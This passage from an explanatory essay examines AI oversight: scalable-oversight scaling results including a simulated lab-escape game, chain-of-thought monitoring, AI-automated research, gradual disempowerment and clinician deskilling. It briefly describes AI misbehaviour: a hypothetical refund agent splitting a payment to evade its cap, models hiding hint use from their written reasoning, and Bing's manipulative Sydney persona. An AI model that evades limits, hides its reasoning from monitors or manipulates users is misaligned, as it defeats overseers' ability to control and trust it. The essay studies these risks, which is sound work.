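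The gain of two points is small, but the steadier judge matters more. In mathematics, researchers can look up the answers and stop training when accuracy starts to fall, but they would not know when to stop in work that nobody can check. The method also needed careful adjustment. The critic could win by writing at length until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words, and a rule like this may not protect a different judge.

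Successful oversight also depends on how far the system is ahead of its supervisor. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used four simulated games to estimate how often an AI would successfully oversee one that was 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. In chess, the weaker player could expect to score about 9% with a gap of that size.

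| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated escape from a laboratory | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The figures come from simplified games and fitted curves, using models that are now old, so they don't estimate the odds of controlling a real system. They do show that each step in a chain of supervisors must be very reliable. If each generation of AI had a 90% chance of successfully overseeing the next, the chance that every step succeeded would drop below half by the seventh.

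Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that people should not start such a chain. He considers AI that is superhuman, general and autonomous "inherently uncontrollable", because people could neither understand nor predict it. These reasons do not establish his conclusion. People can unplug a good chess program even though they cannot predict its moves, and the measured results do not rule out methods that work across small gaps in ability. His remedy is more convincing. He wants developers to build tools that lack at least one of the three properties, such as a superhuman system that only predicts the shapes of proteins. People could supervise such a tool without matching its skill, though they would have to keep others from turning a general-purpose tool into an autonomous agent.

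### AI that does AI research

The gap in capability between people and AI could widen quickly if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation in AI research to keep increasing gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that its forecast contains no sudden jump either. It compares rapid self-improvement to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point is much higher than the one next to it.

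Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to measure how much AI systems contribute to AI research and development. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of this work at the company in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

The increase over six months is more striking than the level. If AI did 26% of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). At 90% it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Most of the acceleration would come when people did very little of the work, so modest gains in speed now are weak evidence against large gains later. But the last tasks may also be the hardest to automate, and researchers would still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

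OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks done by OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention. That figure leaves out failed tasks, so the share of all attempted tasks that agents completed alone is even smaller. If they succeeded at 60 tasks out of 100, for example, they completed fewer than 30 without help.

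The laboratories made all these measurements themselves, and their interests are mixed. High figures may impress investors, but they also support Anthropic's case for legislation. There is little outside evidence, and the results of the two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues are less flattering.

Even if people set the priorities, faster research leaves less time for oversight. If a laboratory develops a new model in two months instead of eight, evaluators who need six weeks to test one have little time to act on what they find. The waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require would guarantee some of that time.

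### Can people read what a model is thinking?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives overseers a chance to catch problems early. If the refund agent writes that a $600 refund exceeds its cap and that three $200 payments would avoid it, a monitor can block the first payment. If the agent writes only "process refund", the monitor has to detect the pattern in the payments. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack learned much of what they know about the agents' motives from this kind of written reasoning.

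This is also one of the few forms of oversight that don't require the overseer to be as capable as the system. Someone who couldn't find a security flaw herself can still understand a sentence in which the system states its plan to use one.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models hints to the answers of test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25% of the cases where it used one. In the rest, someone monitoring the reasoning would have read a plausible explanation that left out the hint. Written reasoning may be more revealing on tasks so hard that a model can't do them without writing down the steps.

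OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. This is the company's own measurement, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. The finding means that OpenAI could rely less on monitoring its flagship model's reasoning as a safeguard, though not that Astra was hiding anything. OpenAI also rated Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity.

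### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people differ by decades. Jack Clark of Anthropic, cited by The Decoder in May 2026, put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though its pauses in autumn 2026 may have made that target harder to reach.

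*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel of experts in April and May. Their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, provided it arrives this century, which they thought 80% likely. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Forecasters on Metaculus, using a different definition, gave October 2032 in July for the "first general AI system". By contrast, the computer scientist Yann LeCun still maintains that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, however much they improve.

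Opinions about control differ at least as much. Engels and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks superintelligence would probably lead to a loss of control. LeCun thinks the probability is negligible, and Amodei put it at 10% to 20% in 2023. None of these estimates is based on similar cases, because there are none. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people using AI to remain a match for it, decline to give a probability.

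An early date matters more because the results of 2025 and 2026 suggest that supervision is not yet reliable. If Clark is right, laboratories have about two years to improve on judges who are correct 58% of the time, compared with more than twenty years if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right.

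## Could people lose control while still formally in charge?

People could lose control of AI by handing over one decision after another, each time for a good reason, until the decisions they still made hardly mattered. This could happen without any system outwitting them or resisting being switched off. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that it could happen to whole societies, and that it could become permanent even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

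### Why do institutions serve people?

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
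4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Failures in one system spread to the others.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much society depends on human work because nobody has seen a society that doesn't. In their example from the economy, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because someone wants her work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI took over most jobs, customers would have less to spend, and companies might earn more by building data centres for one another than by selling coffee.

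If a government gave everyone an income, people might live comfortably while directing a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich.

Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. AI systems can now produce and spread ideas too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody and manipulative. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people did most of the spreading, so Sydney is weak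 evidence that culture could continue without people. But the character persists partly because models can easily imitate it, whether or not it benefits people.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and tend to give them less say. A government that taxed a few AI companies instead of millions of workers might be in a similar position. If it also automated its police and army, it would lose the officers who can refuse an order.

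The oil comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Kulveit and colleagues draw. Norway has plenty of oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found any. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Votes count only if officials and courts act on them, and AI could eventually take over that work too. Still, these cases suggest people can keep a good deal of influence after their labour stops being needed.

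In the fifth step, failures spread in two ways. A company that profits from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. A remedy in one system can also weaken another. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, it protects consumers, but citizens depend on the government for money while it depends less on them. This second problem is the hardest part of the argument to dismiss, because redistribution is the obvious answer to lost wages. Citizens who owned shares in AI companies would depend less on the state. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough, citing the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its wealth.

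### Collapse or drift?

Philosophers and computer scientists have more often worried about a sudden catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the paper's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes it to collapse permanently.

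Her example is a "perfect storm" in 2040. Fake material has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these alone would end civilisation. She compares the process to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

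| | How people lose control | Is there a moment of disaster? |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive risk | A very capable AI system takes it | Yes, the takeover |
| Accumulative risk | Many smaller harms weaken institutions | Yes, the shock that starts the collapse |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people | Not necessarily |

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, institutions break down, but in the relative version of gradual disempowerment they may work better than ever. Crime could fall and the economy could grow while citizens lost influence. Backup systems and better computer security would help against a collapse but would do little about that loss.

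*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both accounts and points out that both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is harder for Kasirzadeh to defend, because chip factories and power stations depend on the economy that is failing in her scenario. A deep recession might stop AI development long before the final collapse. Kulveit and colleagues can more easily assume steady progress, since the economy in their scenario may be booming.

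### The executive who never says no

Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discussed a small-scale version of this problem in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, soon after Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay on normal technology. Cotra imagines a world where people are "CEOs on paper" but have to let AI make all their decisions because every other company does. Narayanan replies, "I think we're definitely headed for that world," but he isn't sure it is a safety risk.

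Suppose the retailer's chief executive has an AI adviser for 100 yes-or-no decisions a year, such as whether to close a particular warehouse, and its advice is right 90 times. She may overrule it whenever she likes, but she has closed the planning department, and the adviser now writes the forecasts she reads. Her best policy is to agree every time, because if she overrules ten recommendations at random, she will on average reverse nine good ones and one bad one, and the company will get 82 decisions right instead of 90.

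If she had kept a few planners who talk to store managers and suppliers, she might choose better which recommendations to overrule. If six of the ten she overruled were wrong, the company would get 92 decisions right. Her veto improves the results only if more than half of the advice she rejects is bad. Since only a tenth of the advice is bad, she has to know something the adviser doesn't to manage that.

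Without the planners, she has authority and the shareholders can hold her accountable, but she has no useful control over individual decisions. She may still control the company's direction. If she tells the adviser to put long-term growth ahead of this year's profit and its advice changes accordingly, the adviser meets the tracking condition for meaningful human control. Taxi passengers likewise control where they go without knowing how to drive, but they can see whether they have arrived. The executive can check the company's bank balance, but she can't tell whether the adviser has followed her instruction to treat staff fairly if she hears about them only from the adviser.

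Executives have always relied on experts. An executive who doubts her finance director can ask an auditor, and she has probably worked in business long enough to recognise nonsense. She could also consult a second AI system from another supplier, which would help where the two systems make different mistakes.

Narayanan compares the change to the internet, which every company now needs to compete. The comparison understates what Cotra describes, because the internet doesn't make business decisions such as which warehouse to close. His better point is that AI's abilities are uneven, so as it takes over some tasks, he expects jobs to shift quickly towards those it can't yet do. Whether the executive keeps control then depends on which tasks those are. If AI is good at strategy but bad at reassuring shareholders, she could be very busy with shareholders while making almost no decisions herself.

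He expects all this to take decades and thinks it is too early to plan for companies that AI runs entirely. He says he would change his mind if AI companies began letting their own systems act as team leaders, handle purchasing and move large sums of money, which he would call "really strong evidence". Anthropic's claim that Claude "led" about a quarter of its AI research is a step in that direction, but it doesn't cover purchasing or payments.

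Yet in his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that a future in which AI systems own and run companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the systems were perfectly aligned. This is consistent with his earlier view, since a world could be safe from rogue AI systems and still give people very little say. But it brings him much closer to the view of Kulveit and colleagues.

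### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

The executive can take her decisions back only if someone still knows how to make them. The best-known evidence that people lose such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The software was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

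The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Allowing for chance, the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. A fall within months is striking because the doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

A change this quick may be due more to attention than to skill. In an earlier experiment, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used the software. Doctors who get used to waiting for a highlighted box might search less thoroughly when they work without the software.

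The researchers did not assign patients at random to the periods before and after AI arrived. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and included more men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) notes that the paper doesn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do much of their searching. If clinics were busier that winter, shorter examinations could explain part of the fall. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less serious growths.

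A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this Polish study. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found none. It tracked how often 13 doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm across 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI.

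| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first period and the last. Six doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days, so this was not a repeat of the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their figures are also consistent with a real decline, since the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points.

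Two other studies are more encouraging. In Japan, Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady over three years, which a comment, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls "a reassuring signal". But the doctors may also have improved with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. In a study of six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that learning with AI improved trainees' later examinations.

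The evidence that doctors lose skill at colonoscopy when they use AI therefore comes from one observational study, and the studies against it are small or flawed. We can't infer much about the chief executive from any of them, because the doctors still did the whole examination while software pointed things out, whereas she has stopped making forecasts altogether. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that people will stop learning a skill once they expect AI to take it over. The retailer would then have nobody to replace its planners when they retired, even if the planners had forgotten nothing.

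### The people on the receiving end

Most people will encounter automated decisions as customers, job applicants or claimants, with no power to overrule them. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks researchers should also examine whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and change it.

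Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 20 claims a day. If one in ten of those customers appeals and a clerk reverses half of the refusals she reviews, one customer gets a refund and 19 don't. Even if the clerk judged every appeal correctly, the agent would wrongly refuse another 20 claims the next day unless someone also corrected the rule behind the refusals.

To help people respond to such decisions, researchers design "recourse" systems, which show a rejected applicant what she would have to change to get a different answer, such as earning another $3,000 to qualify for a loan. Ji calls this a major advance but points out that it starts after someone has chosen what the system rewards. If an applicant learns from a hiring system that she needs two more years in the same job, she knows how to satisfy the employer's rule but gets no chance to argue that the rule is foolish.

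Ji also argues that a system shapes people's choices before it makes any decision about them, for example by turning merit into a score. A student might not apply for a course because the software rates her a poor fit. No official then has to sign a refusal, and she has no refusal to appeal.

If a caseworker can't explain a fraud score and has no grounds to override it, the claimant has nobody to persuade. A right to human intervention, such as the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, helps only if the person who intervenes knows more than the score. People can also act together, as Australians did when they sued over Robodebt. A class action or an election can change a rule for everyone, although it may come years after the harm.

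### Haven't people always delegated?

Markets and bureaucracies already make decisions that no single person controls. Nobody sets the world price of wheat, and hardly anyone understands a whole national tax code, but people have lived with both and mostly become richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these systems are made of people, who can strike, resign or refuse an order, and that a state that failed its people badly enough eventually collapsed. This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how many people AI replaces, because a tax office that automates half its work still has many officials who can object.

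People can also take authority back. Amazon reportedly restored senior approval for AI-written code after its outages, and OpenAI stopped its own training runs. These reversals came soon after the handover, while the staff still knew how to do the work. A retailer that had used an AI agent to handle claims for ten years would have to hire and train clerks while the claims piled up and its rivals carried on. Taking authority back gets more expensive every year unless someone pays to maintain a way of doing the work without AI.

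AI may also give people more power. A citizen could use it to read a 900-page bill in an evening, compare it with what her representative promised and write an objection. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that argue for people's interests. Ministries and lobbyists would have AI too, so she might not gain any influence relative to them. But some benefits don't depend on having an advantage over others. For example, a tenant who uses AI to understand her lease is better off even if her landlord has good lawyers.

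In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) distrust sweeping predictions about AI. They expect "much messier and more varied" futures, as imperfect technology interacts with imperfect institutions. This is a good reason to doubt the last step of the argument for gradual disempowerment, which requires economies, cultures and states around the world to drift the same way without any large country stopping. It is a weaker objection to the earlier steps, since some countries could lose much of their self-government while others kept it.

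### Telling delegation from disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. In culture, they would track how much widely read or watched material people still create, and in politics, how complex new laws are. They admit that nobody yet knows how to tell useful help from a harmful loss of influence, and most of their measures would rise in either case. If AI reads every scan in a hospital, the doctors are still in control if they can tell when it is wrong and act on it.

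It would be more informative to measure what happens when people disagree with a system or have to manage without it.

| What to measure | Sign of useful delegation | Sign of disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| How often overruled advice turns out to have been wrong | More than half the time | No more often than other advice, or nobody overrules it |
| How well people do with the system switched off | Steady results | Results that get worse each year |
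| What happens after a successful appeal | Someone corrects the rule | The same mistake happens again |
| How long a return to manual work would take | Less time than the organisation can survive without the system | More time than that, or nobody knows |

The first measure is easier to apply to refunds than to warehouses, because a company seldom learns what would have happened if it had kept a warehouse open. The Polish centres got the second measure almost by accident, because their software was off on some days. The retailer could copy them by having one clerk decide 100 claims every month without seeing the agent's answers, and could watch for a decline. At five minutes a claim, this would take the clerk about a day, while deciding all 2,000 daily claims by hand would take about 21 clerks.

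Nobody can switch AI off across a whole economy to see how people cope, so the larger claim needs indirect evidence. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about states, governments that come to rely on taxes on AI companies instead of taxes on wages should gradually spend less on education and become less attentive to voters than similar governments that don't. Researchers could test this, but they would probably need decades of data, and by then some of the changes might be hard to reverse.
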